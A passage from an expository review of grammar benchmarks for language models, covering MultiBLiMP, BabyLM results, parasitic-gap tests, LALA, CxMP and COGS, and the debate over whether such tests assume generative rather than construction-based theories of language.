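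A test that the 5-gram model does badly on may still not separate stronger models. That model scored only 62.3% on the English pairs, while all twelve multilingual models scored at least 98%. The 5-gram model's score shows that the pairs require more than neighbouring words, but a model trained on enough English can still get nearly all of them right.

Every model was less accurate on pairs with more words between the polarity item and the word that allows it, although the effect was weaker in larger models. The builders suspected that tokenization makes Turkish hard for small models, because the negative suffix may not be a separate token.

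### Using the same measure for every model

Companies usually release both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, which has also had instruction tuning or other post-training. Jumelet and colleagues found that post-training lowered accuracy on agreement pairs by an average of 3.3 points, but the loss varied a lot between models. The base versions of Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B tied at 90.2% across all 101 languages, while their chat versions scored 89.3% and 85.8%. A tester who compared only the chat versions would miss this tie and conclude that Llama had learned more grammar.

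Chat models usually receive text inside a template that marks who is speaking, and a bare test sentence lacks this template. Jumelet and colleagues tried several templates with the chat versions of Gemma, but the scores did not improve.

The same sentences may test two models differently, because each model family splits words into tokens in its own way. In a statistical analysis, Jumelet and colleagues found that a model was more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the correct form had more tokens. A Finnish or Basque verb might be one token in one model and three in another, which could put the second model at a disadvantage that has little to do with agreement.

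Scores are harder to compare when models process text differently. In the retrospective by Bazin and colleagues, the best small models on BLiMP are based on BERT, which learns by filling gaps in text, and they outscore left-to-right models trained on a similar amount of text. Filling gaps may be a better way to learn grammar from little text, but the testers also scored the two kinds of model differently, so the comparison is partly between scoring methods.

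### Languages with little text on the web

MultiBLiMP covers its 101 languages without a linguist writing templates for each. Jumelet and colleagues built it with a program that works in four steps:

1. It searches the Universal Dependencies treebanks for sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb.
2. It checks that the language really requires the two to agree, by counting how often they do. When a plural noun comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish. Changing a Turkish plural verb to the singular would therefore often leave a perfectly good sentence, so the program drops such cases.
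3. It replaces the verb with a form that has a different number, person or gender, using lists of word forms.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement and word order, and favours rarer combinations of features, such as a misleading noun between subject and verb.

The program reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321. It kept pairs whose counts in the second step were too small to be conclusive, so some of these may not contain an error. Jumelet and colleagues could check only a sample by hand. The benchmark tests only agreement, which favours Indo-European languages.

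Models differ much more in low-resource languages than in English. Jumelet and colleagues call a language low-resource if it is among the 60% with the least text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In these languages, Llama 3 70B scored 81.1% and the weakest model in their main comparison scored 72.5%. Llama 3 70B was reliably better than the 8-billion-parameter version in 48 languages and reliably worse in none. Reliability was judged by the same kind of test as in the example with the 46 disagreements.

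Jumelet and colleagues also tested Goldfish, a family of small models that each learn a single language. Goldfish models were reliably the best in 14 languages, compared with three for Gemma 3 27B and two for Llama 3 70B. In 81 languages, no model had a reliable lead. They counted a lead as reliable if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. This is a lenient threshold, and across 101 languages a few such leads will be luck.

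On the 70 of 101 languages that have a Goldfish model, Goldfish scored 93.8%, Gemma 93.2% and Llama 92.6%. The gap on low-resource languages is wider, at 88.0% for Goldfish and 81.1% for Llama, but those two averages cover different sets of languages. The small models' main advantage is that they do so well with so little text and computing power. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that speakers of poorly served languages may gain more from regional projects than from a small share of a giant model's training data.

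Polarity items separate models further still, because they are much rarer than agreement. *BLiMPPI*'s builders compared six models on the 28 languages that both benchmarks cover:

| Model | BLiMPPI score compared with MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.2 points |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B | −9.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −11.3 |
| Average of all six | −4.7 |

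The twelve multilingual models had their lowest average accuracy in Icelandic (78%), Norwegian Nynorsk (83%) and Slovak (84%). Flaws in the test may explain some of these low scores. Native speakers reviewed samples of sentence pairs in 17 languages and flagged 61 of 638 judgments because the pair lacked the intended contrast. The samples deliberately included the pairs that models had got most confidently wrong. The flagged share was 30% in English, 20% in German and 0% to 7% in languages like Polish, where negative words almost always need another negative. The test's builders corrected or removed the flagged pairs, but they didn't review every language this way.

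Even on this test, the top scores are nearing the maximum. Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, scored at least 93.6% in all 33 languages and averaged 97.9%.

### Models trained on as much text as a child hears

BLiMP can still separate the small models in the BabyLM Challenge. These are the scores that Bazin and colleagues list in their table:

| Model | How it reads | 10 million words | 100 million words |
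|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | fills gaps | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | fills gaps | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | learns both ways | 71% | 86% |
| GPT-2 | left to right | 66% | 75% |

Models trained on 100 million words score up to 11 points apart, and the best is still below the 88.6% that individual human judges score. Bazin and colleagues cite research suggesting that children process syntax like adults by about age five, after hearing about 50 million words, half as many as these models are trained on.

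Bazin and colleagues' text gives GPT-BERT a score of 81% after 10 million words, but the table gives 71%. The discrepancy affects their claim that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words. Ten times as much text would improve GPT-BERT by only 5 points if 81% is correct, but by 15 if 71% is. The other models gained 5 to 9 points, which fits the claim better than a 15-point gain would.

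The choice of test also affects what researchers conclude about training text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children scored 61% on BLiMP, the same as those trained on Wikipedia, and the two groups also tied on Zorro. On PoSH-Bench, however, GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words of mostly spoken, child-oriented text scored 65%, while those trained on Wikipedia scored 49%. With 50 million words, the scores were 69% and 57%. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the effect of child-directed speech is mixed, and suggest that models may not learn the way children do. But the ties could also mean that BLiMP and Zorro aren't sensitive to the difference in training text, at least in models this weak. The PoSH-Bench models were trained on different texts from the models that tied, so the results don't settle which explanation is right.

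### Parasitic gaps

Rare structures may also reveal differences between models. One is the parasitic gap, as in *Which article did you file without reading?* If the first gap is filled, the second becomes unacceptable, as in *Which article did you file the report without reading?* A related pattern, across-the-board extraction, requires a gap in both halves of a coordinated phrase, so *Which article did you file and read?* is acceptable but *Which article did you file and read the report?* is not.

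In 2024 Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested two small models on thousands of such pairs. Both had learned from 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children. According to Bazin and colleagues, they chose correctly this often:

| Model | Parasitic gaps | Across-the-board extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 31% | 69% |
| LSTM | 49% | 21% |

Two of the four scores are far below chance, though Bazin and colleagues describe these models as hardly above it. A model that gets 21% of pairs right scores the ungrammatical sentence higher about four times out of five, so it has learned some pattern that favors ungrammatical sentences. The two models also have opposite strengths, which averaging the two columns would hide.

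In December 2025, Johnsen reported that GPT-4's ratings of English sentences were 100% accurate on parasitic gaps. Its ratings matched the expected values on 83% of the English across-the-board items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones. On the Norwegian items, they were off by an average of two points on the five-point scale.

This is compatible with the earlier study, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text and gave ratings instead of string probabilities. Johnsen's 80 sets of sentences were also spread over three constructions and two languages. That leaves about 13 sets for each combination, so a single set could change a score by about 8 points.

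The answer key also has a problem. One of Johnsen's sentences is *Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?* He marks it as ungrammatical in his list of sentence types, but in his discussion of the results he says that such sentences should generally count as well formed. Most English speakers would accept it. Unless the scoring followed the discussion, a model could lose points for correctly accepting the sentence.

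Tests of parasitic gaps distinguish models trained on child-sized data from much larger ones, but it is unclear whether they would distinguish two large models. To find out, researchers would have to use the same test pairs and measure for both.

### Asking for an analysis

Another way to tell strong models apart is to ask them to explain language rather than choose between sentences. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) put 236 open-ended questions to 17 models. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each. One question asks for a linguistic analysis of the nonsense sentence *precutatording aferts can be retrous*. Another asks what a speaker means by replying "Drop the lore man" to someone who wants to explain their backstory. According to the ideal answer, it could mean either "tell me" or "leave it out". People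 scored each answer from 0 to 2.

These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum, on the 222 questions that Foster and colleagues used for their main comparisons:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 34.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7% |
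| Ministral 3 14B Base | 2.5% |

The test separates models that would all score near the top on English agreement. When Foster and colleagues had the models answer reworded questions and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, 13 of the 17 models kept the same rank. The order of neighbouring models is less certain, since Sol ranked itself above Gemini and the human judges ranked Gemini above Sol. Both Sol and the human judges could see which model had written each answer.

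Foster and colleagues infer from the base models' scores that post-training supplies, piecemeal, the linguistic skills that LALA tests. But on MultiBLiMP's agreement tests, base models did better than their chat versions. The two findings are compatible if the tests measure different abilities. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so it can have learned a great deal of grammar and still score close to zero on LALA. Foster and colleagues also set a lower limit on answer length for the base models than for the post-trained ones, and they compared only two model families.

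LALA measures scholarly analysis much more than grammar. Only 38 of the 222 questions involve word forms and sentence structure, and the models averaged 38% on them. A fluent speaker who had never studied linguistics or *Othello* would also do badly on many of the questions. Answers can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. Claude Fable 5 returned nothing for six questions, including the one about *aferts*, and the judges gave each a zero.

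*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested explicit knowledge more directly. It turned the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of 192 features in 2,660 languages, into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given language has separate words for "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B 24.6%, compared with 23.4% for random guessing. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 53.9%, though identifying that answer requires the answer key.

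The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o did best on widely documented languages such as English (70%) and worst on languages like Maricopa, spoken in Arizona (25%). A Maricopa speaker might not be able to answer these questions either, since few people know whether their language has many or few consonants compared with others. The test measures what a model has read about languages. This helps someone choosing a research assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model can write a grammatical sentence in those languages.

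*Do Large Language Models Grasp The Grammar?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of ability in the same models, using Luxembourgish. GPT-5 extracted 673 points of grammar from a grammar book and wrote example sentences for them. In three tasks, models matched sentences to descriptions of the grammar. In a fourth, they chose between a sentence and an ungrammatical version of it. GPT-5 scored 91% to 95% on the matching tasks but only 61% on the pairs. The other twelve models scored 47% to 58% on the pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

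This may not show that models can describe grammar they can't apply, because the matching tasks are easier than they seem. In one of them, the models also saw an English translation, and Llama 3.2 1B got 88% right even though it could barely translate into Luxembourgish. The model may just have matched the English meaning to the description.

The pairs have their own weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote both sentences in each pair but failed to recognise the correct one 39% of the time. Li and colleagues had local volunteers check a sample of the example sentences, 98% of which contained the intended structure, but they describe no such check of the ungrammatical versions. They also report a 32% violation rate in the generated sentences for the Eifeler Regel, a rule about dropping a final *n*, but counted sentences with these violations as correct because they were not testing that rule. A model with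 a good command of Luxembourgish might therefore reject some of the "correct" sentences. Nearly all the models scored close to chance, so the pairs separate them poorly. Native speakers would have to judge the pairs to show whether the low scores come from the models or the test.

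## Do grammar tests assume one theory of language?

Linguists supply the contrasts and labels for these tests, but they disagree about what a language is. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that most evaluations are based on one view, that symbolic rules generate the sentences of a language, and count a model wrong when it departs from a rule, even if people depart from it too. They suggest that such departures may be "a feature rather than a bug".

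A theory can influence a test's labels, its choice of contrasts, and the conclusion the tester draws from the score. The labels depend on theory less than Weissweiler and colleagues imply. Their criticism applies better to the choice of contrasts and the conclusions.

### Rules and constructions

A rule, as the term is used here, applies to a whole category of words, regardless of which word fills the position. Someone who learns that *simony* is a colour and *blurk* is a noun can work out roughly what a simony blurk is. Most versions of generative grammar describe sentence structure with rules like this and keep them separate from the vocabulary, which includes frequency, similarity and other facts about particular words.

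Construction grammar has no such division. Its basic unit is the construction, a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or use. Constructions include words, idioms, abstract sentence types, and patterns that mix fixed words with open slots. For example, *He charmed his way into the meeting* follows a pattern that takes many verbs but requires the noun *way*. The sentence means he got into the meeting, although *charm* is not a verb of motion. A slot can change how people understand the words that fill it. *Ago* normally follows a period of time, so a listener who hears *three rest stops ago* treats rest stops as a measure of time.

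Weissweiler and colleagues contrast the two views roughly like this:

| | Rules | Constructions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few | Hundreds of thousands |
| What can fill an open position | Anything of the right grammatical category | Only what suits the pattern's meaning and use |
| Influence of frequency and similarity | None | Strong |
| Influence of context | None | Strong |
| Organisation | A list | A network of related patterns |

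Not every generative theory fits the middle column. Butt (2024), in *LLMs and syntactic theory*, writes as a supporter of Lexical Functional Grammar, a generative theory that computer scientists and linguists designed to run on computers. Its developers attached preferences and probabilities to the rules when they built large grammars. Joan Bresnan, who helped create the theory, showed that explaining when people say *gave Mary a book* rather than *gave a book to Mary* requires probabilities and graded judgments. From the other side, Weissweiler and colleagues accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of a language is rule-like, which a single test item can rarely settle.

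### When theories disagree about the label

Generative linguists and construction grammarians both reject *The keys to the cabinet is on the table*. A generative linguist would say that the verb must agree with the head of the subject, and a construction grammarian would say that speakers have learned a pattern linking plural subjects with plural verbs. The two groups also agree on most of the sentence pairs in BLiMP. Some of these pairs test the kind of knowledge that construction grammarians emphasise, such as the fact that *boast* does not take a person as its object. A minimal pair also does not require a sharp line between good and bad sentences, since one sentence only has to be better than the other.

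Tests with yes/no labels, like CoLA, are more open to the criticism that they assume one theory of language, because human judgments come in degrees. Dentella's participants accepted sentences like *Gary still perhaps drives to work* 43% of the time. A model that did the same would match people but be marked wrong each time it accepted one.

Linguistic theories can differ on whether a sentence is grammatical, as the pattern *X is the new Y* shows. Speakers know examples such as *50 is the new 40* and *Orange is the new black*, and can coin others, such as *Semiconductor chips are the new oil*. Weissweiler and colleagues find *Orange is the new oil* odd. If a rule allows any noun phrase in either position, this sentence is grammatical and only its meaning is strange, as with *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. For a construction grammarian, knowing the pattern includes knowing that X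 must now play the part in the culture that Y used to play, so a speaker who has no such comparison in mind is misusing the pattern. Requiring X and Y to be the same kind of thing would not fix the rule, because *103 is the new 101* contains two numbers and still makes little sense.

Suppose a tester pairs *Semiconductor chips are the new oil* with *Orange is the new oil*. A construction grammarian would label the first sentence as better. A generative linguist would probably call both grammatical and leave the pair out, as CoLA leaves out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works. A model that gave the second sentence the higher probability would lose a point on the construction grammarian's test but not on the generative linguist's.

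The construction grammarian's label also has problems. The two sentences express different messages, so a gap in their probabilities may only reflect which message people are more likely to express. Context can also reverse the label. *Orange is the new oil* would be a good headline during a boom in orange juice prices, and *103 is the new 101* would make sense at a college that had just replaced its introductory course. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend adapting test items from real texts, having people rate how natural they sound, and varying the context systematically. Most benchmarks inspired by construction grammarians do not yet do all three.

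### One model, two scores

Theory affects a score most directly when a model has to supply an analysis of a sentence. In dependency parsing, the analysis attaches every word except the main one to another word, its head. Universal Dependencies, the annotation scheme behind the treebanks that MultiBLiMP uses, has become the usual standard. Weissweiler and colleagues object that it assumes one set of grammatical relations for all languages. They add that annotators are inconsistent in how they treat patterns without a clear head, such as *The harder you work, the stronger you become*.

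Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared this scheme with a rival called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies. Universal Dependencies links content words directly, and the rival scheme gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions. The invented sentence *Dogs slept in gardens* shows the difference:

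| Word | Head in Universal Dependencies | Head in the surface-syntactic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | slept | slept |
| slept | none (main word) | none (main word) |
| in | gardens | slept |
| gardens | slept | in |

A program that produced the analysis in the middle column would get all four words right under the first scheme and two of them right under the second.

Kulmizev and colleagues trained probes to recover such trees from the hidden states of two early models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. With information from all of BERT's layers combined, the probes were on average about four points more accurate for Universal Dependencies than for the rival scheme. In some layers the gap reached ten points or more for Italian and Japanese, while for Basque and Turkish the probes did better on the rival scheme. Ordinary parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so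 the rival scheme is not simply harder to learn. The two sets of probes used the same models and sentences and differed only in the linguists' analysis. Kulmizev and colleagues warn against mistaking such annotation for scientific fact.

*Your Theory Is Wrong* compares the internal states of language models with three other grammatical frameworks, including Lexical Functional Grammar, and finds that none of them fully matches. The title implies that the theories are at fault, but the mismatch could also come from the method, which first has to turn the internal states into a graph.

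### What COGS requires

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained models to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For example, *A cat smiled* becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means there is a cat and a smiling event, and the cat does the smiling. They deliberately left gaps in the training sentences, so a verb might appear only in a sentence like *Jane shipped the cake to John*, and the model then had to translate *Jane shipped John the cake*.

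Weissweiler and colleagues, whose example uses *gave*, treat this as a test of rules. They object that speakers choose between the two forms according to dialect, the verb, and the topic of conversation. That is true, but in COGS the model doesn't choose a form. It receives a finished sentence and has to work out who sent what to whom, and speakers who know the pattern agree that the cake was meant for John. Construction grammarians should be at least as confident as generative linguists that a learner can do this, because in construction grammar the pattern itself conveys the transfer.

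Kim and Linzen also left out verbs such as *donate*, which does not fit the second form (*Emma donated the museum the book*). They acknowledge that COGS tests whether a model can extend a pattern, but not whether it extends the pattern too far. A human-like reluctance to overextend the pattern therefore does not affect a model's score, although it is a large part of what construction grammarians want to measure.

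Another part of COGS does go beyond what people can do. The training sentences contain up to two levels of nesting, as in *Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced*, and the test sentences contain three to twelve. A rule for nesting has no upper limit, but there is evidence that people understand such sentences only for about three to five levels. Kim and Linzen therefore reported results for the shallower sentences separately. Their models got 0% to 3% of the shallower sentences right and none of the deeper ones, so leaving out the deeper ones would hardly have changed the result.

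The choice of formula mattered more. COGS counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected formula character by character, including the arbitrary names of variables such as x₁. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning. In one set of test sentences, the object was a name, such as *Paula*, that the model had seen only by itself in training. Deleting a redundant prefix from the variables raised a Transformer's accuracy on these sentences from 62% to 81%. Other changes let simple models succeed on some sentence types where almost every earlier model had failed. But the revised test was still very hard for the models of 2023, so notation explains only part of the failure.

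COGS also produced a result that fits the view, common in generative grammar, that learning structure is distinct from learning words. The models did much better with a familiar word in a new position than with a new combination of structures. For example, their training sentences had phrases like *on the plate* only inside objects, as in *Noah ate the cake on the plate*. Accuracy was close to zero when such a phrase was inside the subject, as in *The cake on the table burned*. Giving the models 100 examples of each new word instead of one considerably improved accuracy on the word cases, but the structural cases involve no new word to learn. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word cases as filling fixed templates.

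Construction grammarians would also expect people to succeed on the cake sentence. In their account, speakers build sentences by putting one construction into a slot of another, and *the cake on the table* can fill the subject slot. When both theories predict that people will succeed, a model's failure is a shortcoming whichever theory is right.

This limitation was not permanent for neural networks in general. Futrell and Mahowald point to a similar case. In 2018, networks learned to turn statements into questions by relying on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

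### Tests built on constructions

Pannitto and Herbelot (2023) argue in *CALaMo* that the usual ways of testing language models come from Chomsky's tradition. In their view, testers mostly ignore the text a model learned from and use one set of correct answers, as if all speakers arrived at the same grammar. Testers also check whether a model combines words by rule, when they could ask how far it can extend a pattern and still make sense.

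Pannitto and Herbelot propose a test without an answer key. At intervals during training, the tester extracts patterns from the training text so far and from the model's output. Each pattern gets a vector, a list of numbers summarising the contexts in which it occurs. If the only "determiner plus noun" phrase a model produces is *the dog*, the general pattern and *the dog* have the same vector. When the model also produces *the cat*, the two vectors move apart, which suggests that the general pattern has become separate from its first example.

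Pannitto and Herbelot's paper contains only preliminary analyses. The method also depends on theory, since a linguist has to decide to look for determiners and nouns. They accept this and treat grammar as the observer's description of what a speaker produces.

Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, kept minimal pairs but used them to test meaning. Each item begins with a sentence that contains one of nine constructions. A plausible or an implausible continuation follows, and the model passes if it gives the version with the plausible one a higher log probability per token. Here are seven of the constructions, with names filled in and an asterisk before the implausible choice:

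| Construction | First sentence | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| *Let alone* | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Helping Emma / \*Lisa is more difficult than helping Lisa / \*Emma. |
| *Way* | Tom pushed his way into the room. | He did so while moving / \*staying. |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Ann works harder than Beth. | The one who becomes stronger is Ann / \*Beth. |
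| Conative | Ann kicked at the ball. | Whether the ball was affected is unclear / \*clear. |
| Ditransitive | Ann bought Beth a gift. | The one who received the gift is Beth / \*Ann. |
| Resultative | Ann pushed Beth awake. | The one who became awake is Beth / \*Ann. |
| Intransitive motion | Ann ran into Beth. | The one who moved is Ann / \*Beth. |

Most constructions come with two questions, such as who gave the gift and who received it, and a version that swaps the two people. A model that always chose the first name would therefore get half of these items right.

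Models trained on child-sized data scored near chance. Of four models with 125 million to 410 million parameters, RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, scored highest at 67%, and the others scored 54% to 57%. In the Pythia family, scores on most constructions began to rise at around 1.4 billion parameters, but scores on *let alone* and the comparative correlative improved substantially only in larger models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions, while GPT-5 interpreted most of them correctly. Instruction tuning generally helped Llama with patterns such as the ditransitive but lowered its scores on *let alone* and the comparative correlative.

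Oba and Sugawara also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. The models' BLiMP scores reached about 80% after some 50 billion tokens and then rose by only a point or two, while their CxMP scores kept improving until the end. Oba and Sugawara conclude that models learn grammatical form early and the meaning of constructions slowly. The contrast is probably real, but the flat BLiMP curve is weak evidence that the models had finished learning form. Other models' scores also tend to stall near 80% when testers compare sentences by string probability.

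CxMP also makes assumptions, because its labels come from what linguists have written about each construction, and ordinary readers don't always agree with them. Oba and Sugawara had three native speakers judge each of 896 items. The majority chose the labeled continuation for 96.65% of all items but only 68% of the conative items, where random guessing would give 50%. Many readers may take *Ann kicked at the ball* to mean that she missed, which would make it clear that the ball was not affected.

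A forced choice can also hide a doubtful label. If Ann ran into Beth, meaning that she met her by chance, Beth may have been moving too. The judges agreed with the labels for this construction 99% of the time, but they could not answer that both women moved.

GPT-5 also wrote the first sentences, and a language model checked whether each one matched its continuation before the item was added to the test. GPT-5's score may therefore be high partly because it or a similar model had already approved the items.

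A model may be able to answer some items without knowing the construction. It could choose *moving* after *Tom pushed his way into the room* just because pushing usually involves movement. Oba and Sugawara addressed this by replacing the content words of four constructions with invented ones. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy dropped sharply but stayed slightly above chance. Edward Kako found in 2006 that people draw the expected meanings from sentences like *The rom gorped the blickit to the dax*, but Oba and Sugawara report no human scores on their invented-word items. They concede that such strange sentences may make a model look less capable than it is.

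Most of CxMP's labels are not specific to construction grammar. A generative linguist would also say that Beth received the gift, and would derive this from the verb and the structure of the sentence. The item tests nearly the same knowledge as *Jane shipped John the cake* in COGS, which Weissweiler and colleagues criticise as a test of rules. Construction grammar mainly influences which contrasts CxMP includes. BLiMP, for example, has no items on what *let alone* implies, because each of its items must include a sentence that breaks a rule.

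Theory also influences the choice of test sentences when sentences look alike but differ in meaning. In *so heavy that it fell*, the weight causes the fall, but in *so happy that she won* and *so certain that it rained*, the happiness doesn't cause the win and the certainty doesn't cause the rain. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models failed to distinguish these patterns. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), by Wesley Scivetti and colleagues, tests constructional meaning with 534 items and reports that GPT-4o and o1 did significantly worse when sentences with identical syntax had different meanings.

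Those items use natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Weissweiler and colleagues consider this format a product of formal logic. People who hear *The boy is depressed; the boy is not depressed* usually look for a sensible reading, such as a disagreement between doctors, before concluding that the speaker has contradicted himself. So even a test of constructions can rely on assumptions from the approach it was meant to replace.

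### Can linguistic theories take the tests?

Steven Piantadosi argued that language models do better than generative grammar on broad tests of syntax and are therefore better theories of language. Chesi (2024), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, partly agrees. He focuses mainly on Minimalism, the version of generative grammar that Chomsky has pursued since the 1990s. Minimalism tries to describe languages with as little machinery as possible. Its central operation, Merge, joins two items into one unit. To build *Alice scolds Bill*, a speaker's grammar first merges *scolds* with *Bill* and then merges the result with *Alice*.

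Chesi describes a 2013 meeting he helped organise in Pavia, where leading generative linguists tried to list the main open problems in syntax. After 16 talks they could not state the problems within one consistent framework, because the assumptions behind one proposal often contradicted those behind another. He thinks mainstream Minimalism, in this state, could not do well on a test collection like SyntaxGym. He calls for complete formal versions of its ideas and a standardised set of crucial data for testing them.

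For Chesi, though, getting the sentences right is only a starting point, and he prefers a theory that captures more of the data with fewer instructions. His short program that derives *Alice scolds Bill* takes less than 300 bytes, and a version with 300,000 vocabulary items takes about 5.5 megabytes, while he puts GPT-3 at about 350 gigabytes. The comparison is lopsided, because his program places no restrictions on what it merges and so cannot tell good sentences from bad ones. But it does show that a generative linguist would want to know how compact a model is, as well as how accurate.

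In *Large Language Models and Minimalism*, Ginsburg (2025) is less sure that such a test of Minimalism is possible. SyntaxGym took its basic phenomena from generative research, so textbooks already contain generative accounts of them, but no single agreed theory covers them all. When Ginsburg wrote a computer model of recent Minimalist proposals, he had to take sides on disputed points, such as whether single words, like *will* in *Will she come?*, move in the syntax or afterwards. A benchmark score would therefore apply only to one linguist's version of Minimalism.

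Ginsburg also denies that a language model is a theory, arguing that it explains nothing about language. ChatGPT correctly told him that *The girl who likes her school friends studies hard* is grammatical and that the version with *study* is not. He attributes this to patterns in the training data, not to an internal grammar. One correct answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Experiments that alter a model's internal states are better evidence, and Futrell and Mahowald cite several as signs that models represent hierarchical structure.

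Butt replies to Chesi that the crisis he describes affects only Minimalism. Lexical Functional Grammar and several other generative theories had mathematical foundations and computer implementations from the start. Her community has created benchmarks and agreed on standard analyses across languages. It also produced the grammar of English at the core of Powerset, a company that Microsoft bought in 2008 for an estimated $100 million.

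She would rather combine rules with statistical learning than choose between them. One of her examples is a 2021 system by Aikaterini Kalouli that used symbolic rules for logical reasoning and a neural network for word meaning, and outperformed the best inference systems of its time. If she is right, a good score for a statistical model does not count against generative grammar as a whole.

### What a score says about a theory

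Lupyan argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that it is "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by one theory of language. Even if that is true, testers still need a source for the contrasts they test. Futrell and Mahowald say that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or in a model, has to use concepts from linguistic theory or reinvent them. They hold that models do not replace theories, and that linguistics offers the best account of how people judge new sentences and how much languages vary. Mahowald also co-wrote the criticism that evaluations rely too much on rules, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two positions.

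Futrell and Mahowald use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern to explain how a theory can be true of a system that does not contain the theory's rules. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the brain consistently corresponds to a belief, but beliefs are real in the sense that they help us predict what people will do. Likewise, "subject" or "filler-gap dependency" may accurately describe what a model does even if no single component of the model stands for it.

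Some generative linguists, including Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, consider language models useless for linguistics. They argue that the models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, while human language rests on a system that builds hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn from strings and still represent more than strings, just as children learn language from a stream of sound. Grammars made of rules, including Minimalist ones, can also assign probabilities.

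Futrell and Mahowald nevertheless think that the success of language models gives more support to usage-based theories, which derive grammar from experience of particular utterances. The models come from that tradition, and critics had long said that such learners could not handle rich hierarchical structure. Futrell and Mahowald would count it as "a striking victory for generativism" if researchers found that the models had learned the structures of generative grammar on their own. They favor usage-based theories because that tradition expected the models to work. A high score on BLiMP adds little to their case, since both sides expect a competent speaker to choose *are* after *keys*.

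Evidence from inside the models can also fit both theories. Kumon and Yanaka found that the same few components of Pythia 1B handled seven filler-gap constructions. Generative linguists could interpret this as a single operation behind all seven, and construction grammarians could interpret it as a family of related patterns.

Kanishka Misra and Mahowald removed every example of a rare English construction, as in *a beautiful five days*, from a model's training text. According to Weissweiler and colleagues, the model still learned something about the construction because related ones remained. Construction grammarians expect particular patterns to depend on one another in this way. A theory that consists only of a few general rules would have to explain why it matters which related patterns the model had seen.
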